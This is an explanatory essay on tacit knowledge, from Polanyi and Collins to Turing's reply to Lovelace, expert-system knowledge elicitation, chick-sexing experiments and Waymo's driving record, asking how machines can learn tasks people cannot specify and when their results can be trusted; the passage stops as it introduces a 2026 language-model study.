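# Teaching AI systems tasks that people cannot specify, and deciding whether to trust the result

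## Knowing how to do something without being able to say how

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in doing something but cannot fully put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few can say how they recognized it. The same is true of much skilled work, such as reading a chest scan or choosing which of forty short stories to publish. People have always passed such skills on, mainly by letting a learner watch, try and take correction. Passing them to a machine is harder, because programming a computer ordinarily means writing out the steps, and people cannot fully describe the steps they follow in these tasks. Many of the tasks are also hard to specify. To specify a task is to state in advance, in words or code, what counts as doing it correctly.

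Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly train systems instead of writing out the steps of a task. They supply examples, comparisons or scores, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until its results improve. Training has produced machines that do many things their makers cannot explain. The difficulty now lies in supplying the training material and in deciding whether to trust a skill that nobody can write down.

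### Polanyi on parts and wholes

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that we can recognise a face we know among a thousand, even among a million, yet usually cannot say how. He concluded that most of this knowledge cannot be put into words, but he did not claim that we can say nothing about a familiar face.

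In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explained tacit knowing in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole face, and is aware of the eyes and jaw only as things that contribute to its look. Polanyi called awareness of the whole "focal" and awareness of the parts "subsidiary", and he described tacit knowing as attending from the parts to the whole. He compared it to feeling one's way in the dark with a stick. A beginner notices the handle jerking against the palm, but with practice stops noticing the jerks and feels the far end of the stick touching something.

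A small experiment of Polanyi's shows how much people rely on clues they aren't attending to. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger towards your eye, it seems to swell. Without the paper it seems to stay the same size, because the things at the edge of your view, which the paper hides, help to hold its apparent size steady. You could look at those things directly, but nobody can experience other clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, so introspection can't help anyone describe them. Attending to the parts of a skill can also disrupt it, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may become unable to keep playing. In a 1962 article Polanyi concluded that people can say what they know by attending to it, but are unsure or ignorant of what they know only by relying on it for something else.

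Sometimes a skill can be described, but the description does not help people learn it. A cyclist who starts to tip stays upright by steering a curve towards the side of the tip. Polanyi's rule is that the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, or r ∝ v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. Riders have to learn to act on the rule without consulting it, and people who have never heard of it do so every day.

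One might reply that teachers plainly do get such skills across, so the knowledge must be tellable after all. Polanyi thought this a mistake about what teaching does. Students in practical classes learn to identify diseases, rocks and plants, but the teacher only puts specimens in front of them. The student has to find the characteristic look for himself, and afterwards cannot tell it either. As laboratory evidence he cited the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, yet could not say which syllables those were. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960.)

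Polanyi went on to claim that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, argues that his argument requires two things to be true whenever someone recognises something: that they recognise it by other features, and that they are not attending to those features. Neither seems true in general. It is hard to name any further features by which one recognises a colour. And a man who recognises his raincoat by the way the sleeve meets the shoulder may be attending closely to that detail but lack the words to describe it, though he can still point and say "like this". Thornton therefore defines tacit knowledge more narrowly, as practical knowledge that people can convey by demonstration in a particular setting, but not in words alone.

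Chick-sexing, the standard example of an inexplicable skill, supports the narrower version. Chick-sexers tell male from female chicks a day after hatching. According to the figures Thornton collects, beginners can sort about 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy after four to six weeks of training, and sexers with years of practice can sort more than 1,000 an hour with 98% accuracy. The theory was simple, a difference in the genitals, and many trainees began with diagrams, which they later outgrew, although some accounts imply that even the sexers have no idea how they do it. Trainees needed weeks to learn to see the difference in a live chick, at speed, while handling changed the cue they were looking for.

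### Three reasons for not being able to say

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by watching scientists try to copy one another's apparatus. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser, and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Every group that got a laser working had been in personal contact with people who already had one. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an article critical of Collins, retells how one lead had to be short because its inductance mattered. The early builders did not necessarily know this, but they copied designs in which the lead happened to be short.

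Cases like this led Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, to divide what Polanyi had put under one heading into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if somebody made the effort. For example, a host might forget to tell a guest that the front door opens only if you lift the handle, because the family no longer notices doing it. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason": people keep secrets or do not realise what the other person needs to hear.

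Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in it. Speaking a language takes some collective knowledge, and so does cycling through traffic, because the rider has to know what other road users will expect and forgive.

Collins ranks the three kinds by how hard they are to make explicit. Relational knowledge can be made explicit as soon as somebody asks the right question. Somatic knowledge can in principle be explained by scientific study, and Polanyi's formula, useless to a human rider, might work for a robot with much faster reactions. Collins thinks nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might prove him wrong. A single job usually involves more than one kind. In his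 analysis of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable depends on the people who will eat it.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. It was by a physics professor, and one reader remarked that he knew how to write a scientific paper, but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up. Collins listed eight reasons for this judgement. Seven came from the physicists, including that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that something in the style was off, and that the authors and citations formed a closed circle. The physicists could therefore give reasons, but those reasons are hard to turn into a procedure.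 Somebody could build an index of self-citation, for instance, but it is hard to know where to set the threshold.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins describes tasks when he should be describing knowledge, since whether a robot can ride a bicycle by following a formula has no bearing on how a human cyclist knows how to ride. This seems a fair philosophical complaint. But someone who wants a machine to do the job needs to know about the task, and Collins's division helps by separating what a particular expert cannot describe from what nobody could.

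### Saying, showing and judging

Polanyi and Collins both focus mainly on whether people can say how they do something. A person teaching a machine may also be unable to demonstrate the task, or to tell a good result from a bad one. These three inabilities can easily occur separately, though writers often conflate them.

| Task | Can the teacher say how to do it? | Can the teacher demonstrate it? | Can the teacher tell a good result from a bad one? |
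|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a bus in a photograph | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| A backflip by a simulated robot | No | No; a person cannot work the robot's joints well enough | Yes, by watching |
| Judging a safety argument too complex to follow | No | No | Not reliably |

These inabilities do not always appear in the order of the columns. For example, a chess master can demonstrate strong play but may not know whether an odd-looking move by a stronger program is brilliant or a blunder.

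The last column matters most for training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute provide terms for it in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their larger worry is about handing AI safety research over to AI. Following the AI researcher Jan Leike, they place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, which means that people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. Their examples are proving a mathematical statement and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

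A task is crisp if its result is clearly right or wrong, whether or not anyone can say how to do it. Mathematicians can't give a recipe for finding proofs, but a finished proof is either valid or not.

People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a picture of a bus, even though they cannot say precisely what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the name hard-to-supervise for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random errors vary from judge to judge, so adding judges tends to cancel them out. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of case, and other judges are likely to make them too. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have produced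 the same wrong answer with greater confidence. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson and Morley experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is supervising. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a non-expert, because the expert can show where the non-expert went wrong. A blood-test report is a fair example. The difficult cases are those with no such expert.

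### Rules, training and what carries over

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) gives a short history of the two ways to build a machine that does a skilled job. Until roughly the 2010s, the dominant method was to write rules. In the "expert systems" boom of the 1980s and 1990s, programmers interviewed specialists and tried to turn what they knew into code. Such a program follows rules that a person can read, but it lacks whatever the specialists could not tell the programmers. The limit argument, which holds that a machine can do no more than people can explain or demonstrate, is most persuasive for programs of this sort.

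Most trained models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as the grid of pixels in a photograph, into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, and so are the outputs. The training procedure compares each output with some signal of what was wanted, shifts the weights slightly to make better outputs more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained model may recognize buses very well, but its developers never wrote a rule for recognizing them, and a reader could not find one written in the model.

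The teacher contributes the teaching signal, which is whatever people supply for the machine to learn from. The signal may be a label, the answer attached to a training example. People can provide labels by marking photographs "bus" or "no bus", or labels can come from a later outcome, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed. The signal may also be a reward, a score for an attempt. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Collins describes the purest case, in which a chess program plays millions of games against itself and strengthens the moves that eventually led to wins. Nobody tells it which moves are good, but the rules of chess determine who won, and that is enough for it to surpass every human player within a day or two. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, had predicted that no computer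 would ever beat a grandmaster, but programs that calculated many moves ahead had done so even before self-taught programs existed.

A label gives the answer but not how anyone arrived at it. Like Polanyi's student with the rock specimens, the model receives examples and has to find what connects them. The pattern it finds may not be the one the teacher had in mind. If every bus in the training photographs is red, a model that responds to large red shapes can score perfectly.

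The fault shows up only when the pictures change, so engineers care about generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves on cases unlike those in its training. They usually test it by holding back some labelled examples, or collecting new ones under different conditions, and comparing the model's answers with the labels. This works for buses because people can recognise a green bus in a photograph. When nobody can judge the new cases, there are no reliable labels to compare the answers with, so, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, generalisation cannot be measured directly.

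## The argument that machines can do only what people can explain or demonstrate

Polanyi wrote about people, but many writers have drawn a conclusion about machines from what he observed. In its older form the limit argument concerns explanation alone:

1. A machine can do a task only if a programmer has written out the steps.
2. A programmer can write out the steps only if somebody can put into words how people do the task.
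3. For many tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody can put this into words.
4. Therefore machines cannot do those tasks.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Polanyi's examples are good evidence that people can't say how they do many things, so most of the dispute has been over the premise about the programmer. That dispute began more than a century before he wrote.

### Lovelace and Turing

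In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could still tell people things they didn't know, because somebody had to know the series of operations but didn't have to have worked through them. She hoped the engine would settle quantities that were too laborious to calculate reliably by hand, such as the small corrections astronomers apply to the moon's orbit. The astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 published corrections.

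Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, answered Lovelace in a paper on whether machines can think. He agreed that nothing she had seen gave her reason to expect a machine that learns. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible. Even if machines can do only what people know how to order them to do, that may include learning.

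Turing also responded to the related claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He thought it rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered philosophers and mathematicians prone to. Programmers know the rules they wrote, but they have to run the program to find out what the rules will produce.

Turing then took up an objection closer to Polanyi's, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. A person may have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. They may decide that it is safest to stop, but this could cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop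 at red lights", which a person can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not its owner knows them. His example of a law of behaviour was that if you pinch a man he will squeak. People might have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour in everything they do.

Even so, finding such laws by observing behavior alone may be hopeless. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

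Turing therefore proposed that the programmer write a simple program, something like a child's mind, and educate it instead of finding the rules. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and he thought educating a simple one would be quicker. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, but by a method he admitted was too unorthodox to count as a real success. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so he found it strange that people still insisted a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

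### What the programmer has to know

The argument stayed persuasive for decades after Turing's reply because programmers still wrote nearly all useful software by hand. Hubert Dreyfus gave it its best-known philosophical form in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Dreyfus held that computers would never drive cars because people drive by a bodily skill that nobody can lay out as the explicit instructions a computer needs, not because driving was too complicated for computers.

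The economist David Autor named the problem "Polanyi's paradox". In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he wrote that a programmer "must first fully understand the sequence of steps" in a task, and then write a program that makes the machine follow them. He illustrated the difficulty with the task of recognizing a chair. An engineer might tell the computer that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back. Some chairs have no back, so the engineer makes the back optional, and the program starts to accept tables. Any schoolchild can do better, but nobody knows exactly what the child knows that the program lacks.

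Autor described two ways in which engineers were already getting around the limit argument, although readers often take him to be defending it. He called one of them environmental control, which means changing the surroundings until the difficult part of the job disappears. In warehouses that used a system made by Kiva, a company Amazon bought in 2012, robots slid under whole racks of shelving and carried them to people, who picked out the items by hand while a laser pointer showed them where to reach. The robots needed only a level floor and a dispatch program. Nobody had to describe how a human picker finds an item, because the robots didn't do that part of the job.

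A machine may do a different task with the same result, or do the same task by different steps. Chess programs that won by calculation, for example, did not play as grandmasters do. This undermines the premise that programmers need an account of how people do a task.

Machine learning is the other way to get around this problem, because it needs labelled pictures of chairs but no definition of a chair. Autor noted the irony that programmers can't find out from the trained program why it decides as it does, just as a child can't explain how they recognise a chair.

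Autor also reported some doubts about learning from examples. A chair is made for a person to sit on, and that purpose may not show in a picture. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, and seeing that it would make a bad one takes a little thought about human anatomy. Some researchers suspected that learning from examples would be right on average but miss the important exceptions. Autor found the tools of 2014 inconsistent, mostly "so-so" and occasionally uncannily accurate. Much of that assessment is now out of date, but the worry about exceptions has held up better, as the driving record below suggests.

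### Showing instead of telling

If a machine can learn from examples, a defender of the limit argument can retreat to a broader version:

1. A machine can get a skill only from people who explain it or demonstrate it.
2. A machine that learns from demonstrations can do no better than the demonstrators.
3. For some tasks nobody can give either an explanation or a good demonstration.
4. Therefore machines cannot do those tasks, and at other tasks they cannot surpass the best people.

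A counterexample to this appeared in 1959, before Polanyi published *The Tacit Dimension*. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers (draughts). It looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach using a weighted sum of features of the board. Samuel gave it the rules and a list of features he thought might affect winning. He fixed a large weight on being ahead in pieces, but did not specify how much the other features mattered, or even whether they were good or bad. The program played against a copy of itself and kept adjusting the weights so that its score for a position came closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. After eight or ten hours of play, it played better than Samuel.

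Samuel could not have explained or demonstrated how to play at that level. Later programs have gone much further in games and in mathematics, where the rules or a proof checker determine whether an attempt has succeeded. Turing's point about consequences explains where the extra skill comes from. The best move in a checkers position follows from the rules, but no person can see it at a glance. A program that plays thousands of games is working out consequences of what its author told it, and the author may know very few of them.

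The teacher still has to supply some kind of signal. Turing argued that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them applied. In modern terms, a yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, so *n* signals can pick out at most one behaviour from 2ⁿ. Twenty signals are enough to choose among 1,048,576 possibilities, but not to teach a poem. In Turing's example, a child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which to give orders.

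His bound applies only to what passes from teacher to pupil. In checkers that can be very little, because the rules determine which line of play wins, and the machine can try as many lines as it has time for. No rule determines which of two short stories is better, so the machine has to learn that from the editor's signal, unless it has already learned it from other human writing.

So a weaker version of the argument holds. Engineers can train a machine on a task only if something separates better attempts from worse ones, such as a win against an opponent or an editor's choice. The machine will learn whatever that something actually favours, including an editor's odd tastes. When neither people nor events can separate good attempts from bad, engineers cannot train the machine on the task directly, though it might still manage the task because it learned something related.

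### Driving in traffic

Driving is a natural test of the forecasts because the people who made the argument repeatedly used it as an example. Polanyi wrote that studying the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Dreyfus's forecast was about driving. According to Lowney, Collins also argued in his 2010 book that computers would not drive through traffic to a destination, because that requires social knowledge that no algorithm can capture.

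Autor was more careful, and in 2014 he thought the public had misunderstood Google's experimental self-driving car, which he compared to "a train running on invisible tracks". The car could not handle an unfamiliar road. It checked its sensor readings against maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and it called on its human operator when the two differed, for instance when a police officer was directing traffic.

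That project became Waymo, which carries paying passengers in driverless cars. It had opened in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator's data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

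Through June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo made these comparisons itself, though the crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the federal safety regulator. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and leaves freeways out of the benchmark. It also raises the human rate of crashes with any reported injury, because the regulator estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's. Waymo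 doesn't correct the serious-injury figures this way, so if anything they probably understate the human rate.

The forecast that computers would never do this was wrong, but the cars still rely to some extent on Autor's invisible tracks. Quartz (2026) notes that they travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped. An accident in San Francisco also closely resembled Turing's example of a broken traffic light.

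On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and said they got through 7,000 of them. But Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that some cars froze and caused traffic jams. When uncertain, a car could send the company a request to confirm the safest choice, and according to Smart Cities Dive there were more requests than Waymo could answer. Waymo ordered the fleet to pull over, and later updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Waiting for confirmation was sensible for any one car, but many cars waiting at once blocked the streets, which is the kind of further difficulty Turing had in mind.

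The cars mostly coped with the blackout, and their long-run record is far better than that of human drivers, so the blackout doesn't show that the forecast was right. It does show how the engineers built cars that could drive without writing down how people do it. They combined maps, trained networks and a few written rules, and kept people on call for cases that none of these covered.

### Jobs

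Economists have used the paradox to predict which jobs computers will take. Autor expected computers to replace people in "routine" work, meaning work with an exhaustive set of rules, such as bookkeeping, and to make people more valuable in work that needs judgement and flexibility. The decline of middle-skilled office and factory jobs fitted the first prediction well, but the second held up less well after 2000. Between 1999 and 2012 the share of American college graduates working in professional, technical and managerial jobs fell by more than a percentage point, and the share in manual service jobs rose by 1.5 points. Autor doubted that computers were the cause, since business spending on them had also fallen sharply. He suspected the end of the dot-com boom, the financial crisis and competition from China.

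Today's chatbots learned from text, and so from the knowledge that people have written down. They might therefore compete most with workers who have studied a job but have little experience of doing it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for this pattern in American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. They suggested that AI replaces book-learning more readily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

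This reading is plausible, but payroll records list workers' ages and job titles and don't measure their tacit knowledge. Employers who expect AI to improve might also stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, whatever the beginners know.

Business writers still use the paradox much as Dreyfus might have. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026) describes a Forbes article that cited Autor's research to argue that AI cannot mimic intuition built over years of experience. Unconscious pattern recognition is a poor example, because machine learning is best at finding patterns that nobody can describe. The shortage of good feedback to learn from is probably a better defence of executives, because a company makes few large decisions, their results take years to arrive, and luck affects them a good deal.

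### What the argument's defenders say now

The strongest argument that some skills remain out of machines' reach is based on collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society. Lowney recounts two of Collins's examples. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but that would be a wrong move, and it is wrong only because the community of martial artists makes it so. Collins also held that a computer cannot tell when a writer has misspelled a word on purpose. A programmer could add code to allow for deliberate misspellings under certain conditions, but then the programmer would be making the social judgement.

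The spelling example is less convincing now, because today's chatbots usually recognise a deliberate misspelling from its context, though nobody gave them a special rule for it. The martial arts example is still more convincing, as a point about where standards come from. A machine can learn a community's standards from a record of its judgements, but it will need new judgements when the community changes its mind.

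Collins also defends his argument by taking a machine's success at a task to show that the skill could be made explicit all along, since engineers can take the machine apart and state how its parts produce the result. Self-driving cars would then show only that driving depends less on collective knowledge than he had supposed. But by this reasoning, no success by a machine could ever count against the argument. Collins seems to have seen this problem, because he named a test, in which a machine must show common sense on any subject in a demanding version of Turing's conversation game.

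Lowney argues that a machine can perform a skill without making it explicit. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate units, and the intermediate results mostly match no human concept. Any description in ordinary words will fit only roughly and will need revising as exceptions turn up. Collins points out that such networks run on ordinary digital computers, so every step can be read. Lowney replies that you could not tell from a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken, because that depends on what engines are for.

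He seems to be right about this. A printout of every weight in a face-recognition network would leave nothing out, but nobody would learn to recognise a face from it. This point weakens the limit argument more than it supports it, though. If machines can have skills that remain just as hard to put into words, that difficulty is no reason to think a skill is beyond them. Lowney accepts that cars now drive themselves, but he holds that computers cannot yet do what people do with collective knowledge, and that machines, unlike animals, do not experience the clues they rely on. The second claim is about what it is like to have a skill, and has little bearing on which tasks a machine can do.

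### Learning what people could have said

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati raised the opposite worry in 2021, writing that Polanyi's paradox was turning into "Polanyi's revenge". Machines had become good at perception, where people have no explicit knowledge to offer, after the internet made labelled pictures and recordings plentiful. He feared that researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from this success and now wanted machines to learn everything from data, even where people know the rules and would gladly supply them.

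One project he cited trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He had also heard of companies that convert their standard operating procedures into data so that a model can learn the procedures from the data. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the manual and insists on learning the job by watching colleagues.

Kambhampati complained partly about waste, but he cared more about what people lose when they can neither instruct a system nor follow its reasons. A doctor and a diagnostic program, for example, may share only the raw image they both work from. Defenders of learning reply that human brains are also networks and came to handle explicit rules, so trained systems may eventually do the same. Kambhampati agreed that they might, but thought this was a poor reason not to give them advice in the meantime.

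Since he wrote, part of the problem has eased. People now tell chatbots what they want in ordinary sentences, much as Turing hoped to give orders to his child machine. But a trained model does not carry out a sentence the way a computer carries out a line of code, and it may follow an instruction in most cases but not in others. Rules enforced by a conventional program are still useful where somebody can write them. Anyone handing a task to a machine therefore needs to find out how much of the skill experts in the task can put into words when asked properly.

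## Asking experts to put their skill into words

In the 1970s and 1980s, hospitals, companies and universities wanted expert systems, so getting specialists to state the rules they used became a paid job. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whose group built several of the early systems, called the person who did this a knowledge engineer.

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and saw the long apprenticeships of doctors and researchers as a sign of this. But he was more hopeful than Polanyi, because in his experience a second person could uncover this knowledge as long as the expert was working through many specific problems at the time.

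### How knowledge engineers worked

Stanford engineers built PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, with a lung specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, using 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases. They turned what the specialist knew into if-then rules, added the rules to the program and ran it on more cases. Sometimes its diagnosis followed logically from the rules but was still wrong, which surprised the specialist and occasionally frustrated him. The team used each wrong diagnosis to find a gap or an inconsistency to repair.

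They ended up with 55 rules that no medical textbook recorded. Under one rule, the program concludes with a certainty of 0.9 out of 1 that a patient has emphysema if the airways are at least mildly obstructed, gases pass poorly from the lungs into the blood, the lungs hold at least 110% of the predicted volume, and too much air stays behind after breathing out. The specialist spent less than 50 hours on the project. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the engineers required.

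Feigenbaum's group also automated some of the questioning. Their program TEIRESIAS worked alongside MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. When a doctor disagreed with a MYCIN diagnosis, TEIRESIAS showed him the rules behind it, step by step, until he identified the mistake. He then corrected the rule or added a new one, and the program reran the case. A doctor who could not list his own rules from memory might still spot a mistaken step in someone else's reasoning.

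Hoffman's *Eliciting knowledge from experts* sorts elicitation techniques into analysis of the expert's usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks that bring out an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking about it. In a contrived task, an engineer might give a doctor only half of the usual test results and note which of the missing ones she asks for. Many engineers recorded experts thinking aloud as they worked, then analysed the recordings. Cognitive task analysis, which often combines interviews with observation, breaks a job into decisions and tries to establish what the expert notices and considers at each one.

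The technique affects what the engineer learns. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification*, a table of these methods, lists "solution strategies" as the product of discussing problems with an expert. For the tutorial interview, in which the expert gives a lesson, it lists "Whatever expert teaches!" Such a lesson will probably leave out anything the expert no longer notices doing.

By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling the acquisition of knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems, and the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became the standard name for it. The part of a program that applied the rules was easy to reuse. PUFF's engineers started with MYCIN and removed its rules about infections. But getting new rules took long sessions between a busy specialist and an engineer who had learned enough of the subject to ask good questions. Nobody could tell in advance which rules were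 missing, so the questioning had no obvious end.

In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff, whose company had experience of building these systems, doubted that getting knowledge from experts was always so hard. He suggested that it might be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, "depending on the expert and the expertise". The 50 hours spent on PUFF support his view. But engineers may not find out which kind of expertise they are dealing with until they try, and the experts' own opinion can mislead them.

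A program could also find rules without questioning anyone. Feigenbaum's group had a chemistry program, DENDRAL, that worked out the structure of molecules from the fragments they break into inside a mass spectrometer. A companion program, META-DENDRAL, searched measurements of known molecules for rules about how they break. Its rules rivalled those that chemists had supplied. It also produced rules for one complex family of molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. Chemists had not been able to write these rules themselves, but they could check them, and they judged them excellent.

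### Sexing chicks from a written instruction

A person can search for rules in the same way. Chick-sexing seems a hard skill to try this on, because it supposedly cannot be explained. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tested how much of the skill someone other than the expert could put into words.

Biederman, a psychologist, had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a textbook figure of male and female chicks' genitals without seeing what distinguished them. A newspaper article led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson at work and asked him to circle the critical part of each picture in the figure, which is a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the shapes, and Carlson agreed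 that this was how to tell the sexes apart.

Some of the chick sexers could partly describe the difference, calling males "round" and females "pointy". The five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. None of them recalled seeing a simple diagram of the difference in training, though trainees elsewhere began with diagrams.

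Biederman and Shiffrar then showed 18 pictures, nine of each sex, to 36 students and academics with no experience of the job. After everyone had judged the pictures once, participants at one university spent about a minute reading a page of instructions with a few sketches. The instructions were to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A male would look round and full there, like a ball or a watermelon. A female would look flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Participants at the other university got no instructions. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a different order, without having learned their scores.

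| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | (one attempt only) |

Guessing would give about 50%. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests, more strongly than the accuracy figures do, that the page described something the professionals use.

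The experiment does not show that a minute's reading is worth more than the professionals' average of 24 years in the job. The pictures came from a set made to show rare and difficult types, which suited the experiment because the professionals would make enough errors to compare. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that on an ordinary mix of chicks the professionals would have scored 84.1% from pictures and the instructed novices 89.8%. The professionals said they were about 99% accurate on live birds. A sexer holding a live chick can change the pressure on the bump and watch its shape change, which isn't possible with a photograph. The job also takes dexterity that the novices had not learned. There were only five professionals, and the two groups of novices came from different universities, so the novices were not randomly assigned to groups.

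The novices would still not have been accurate enough for a hatchery. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correctly sexed chick and charged them 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even. At 89.8% accuracy, a novice would have lost about 2.7 cents per chick. The professionals had needed two or three months to reach 95%, and several years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that sexers recognise many of these types by their resemblance to earlier birds, because the simple difference in shape is not visible in them. They suggested that an album of rare types, which would consist of labelled examples rather than further rules, would speed up the learning.

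So the common cases depended on a rule that fits in a few sentences, and the rare ones mostly on memory for examples. Carlson could show the researchers where to look, and they identified the features that mattered. In Collins's terms, part of a skill that seemed somatic was relational, because it became explicit once someone asked the right question about suitable pictures.

### Letting a language model find the pattern

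Biederman and Shiffrar's analysis depended on an expert's time and some luck. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, do the analysis. They studied how a tutor should reply when a primary-school child makes a mistake in mathematics.

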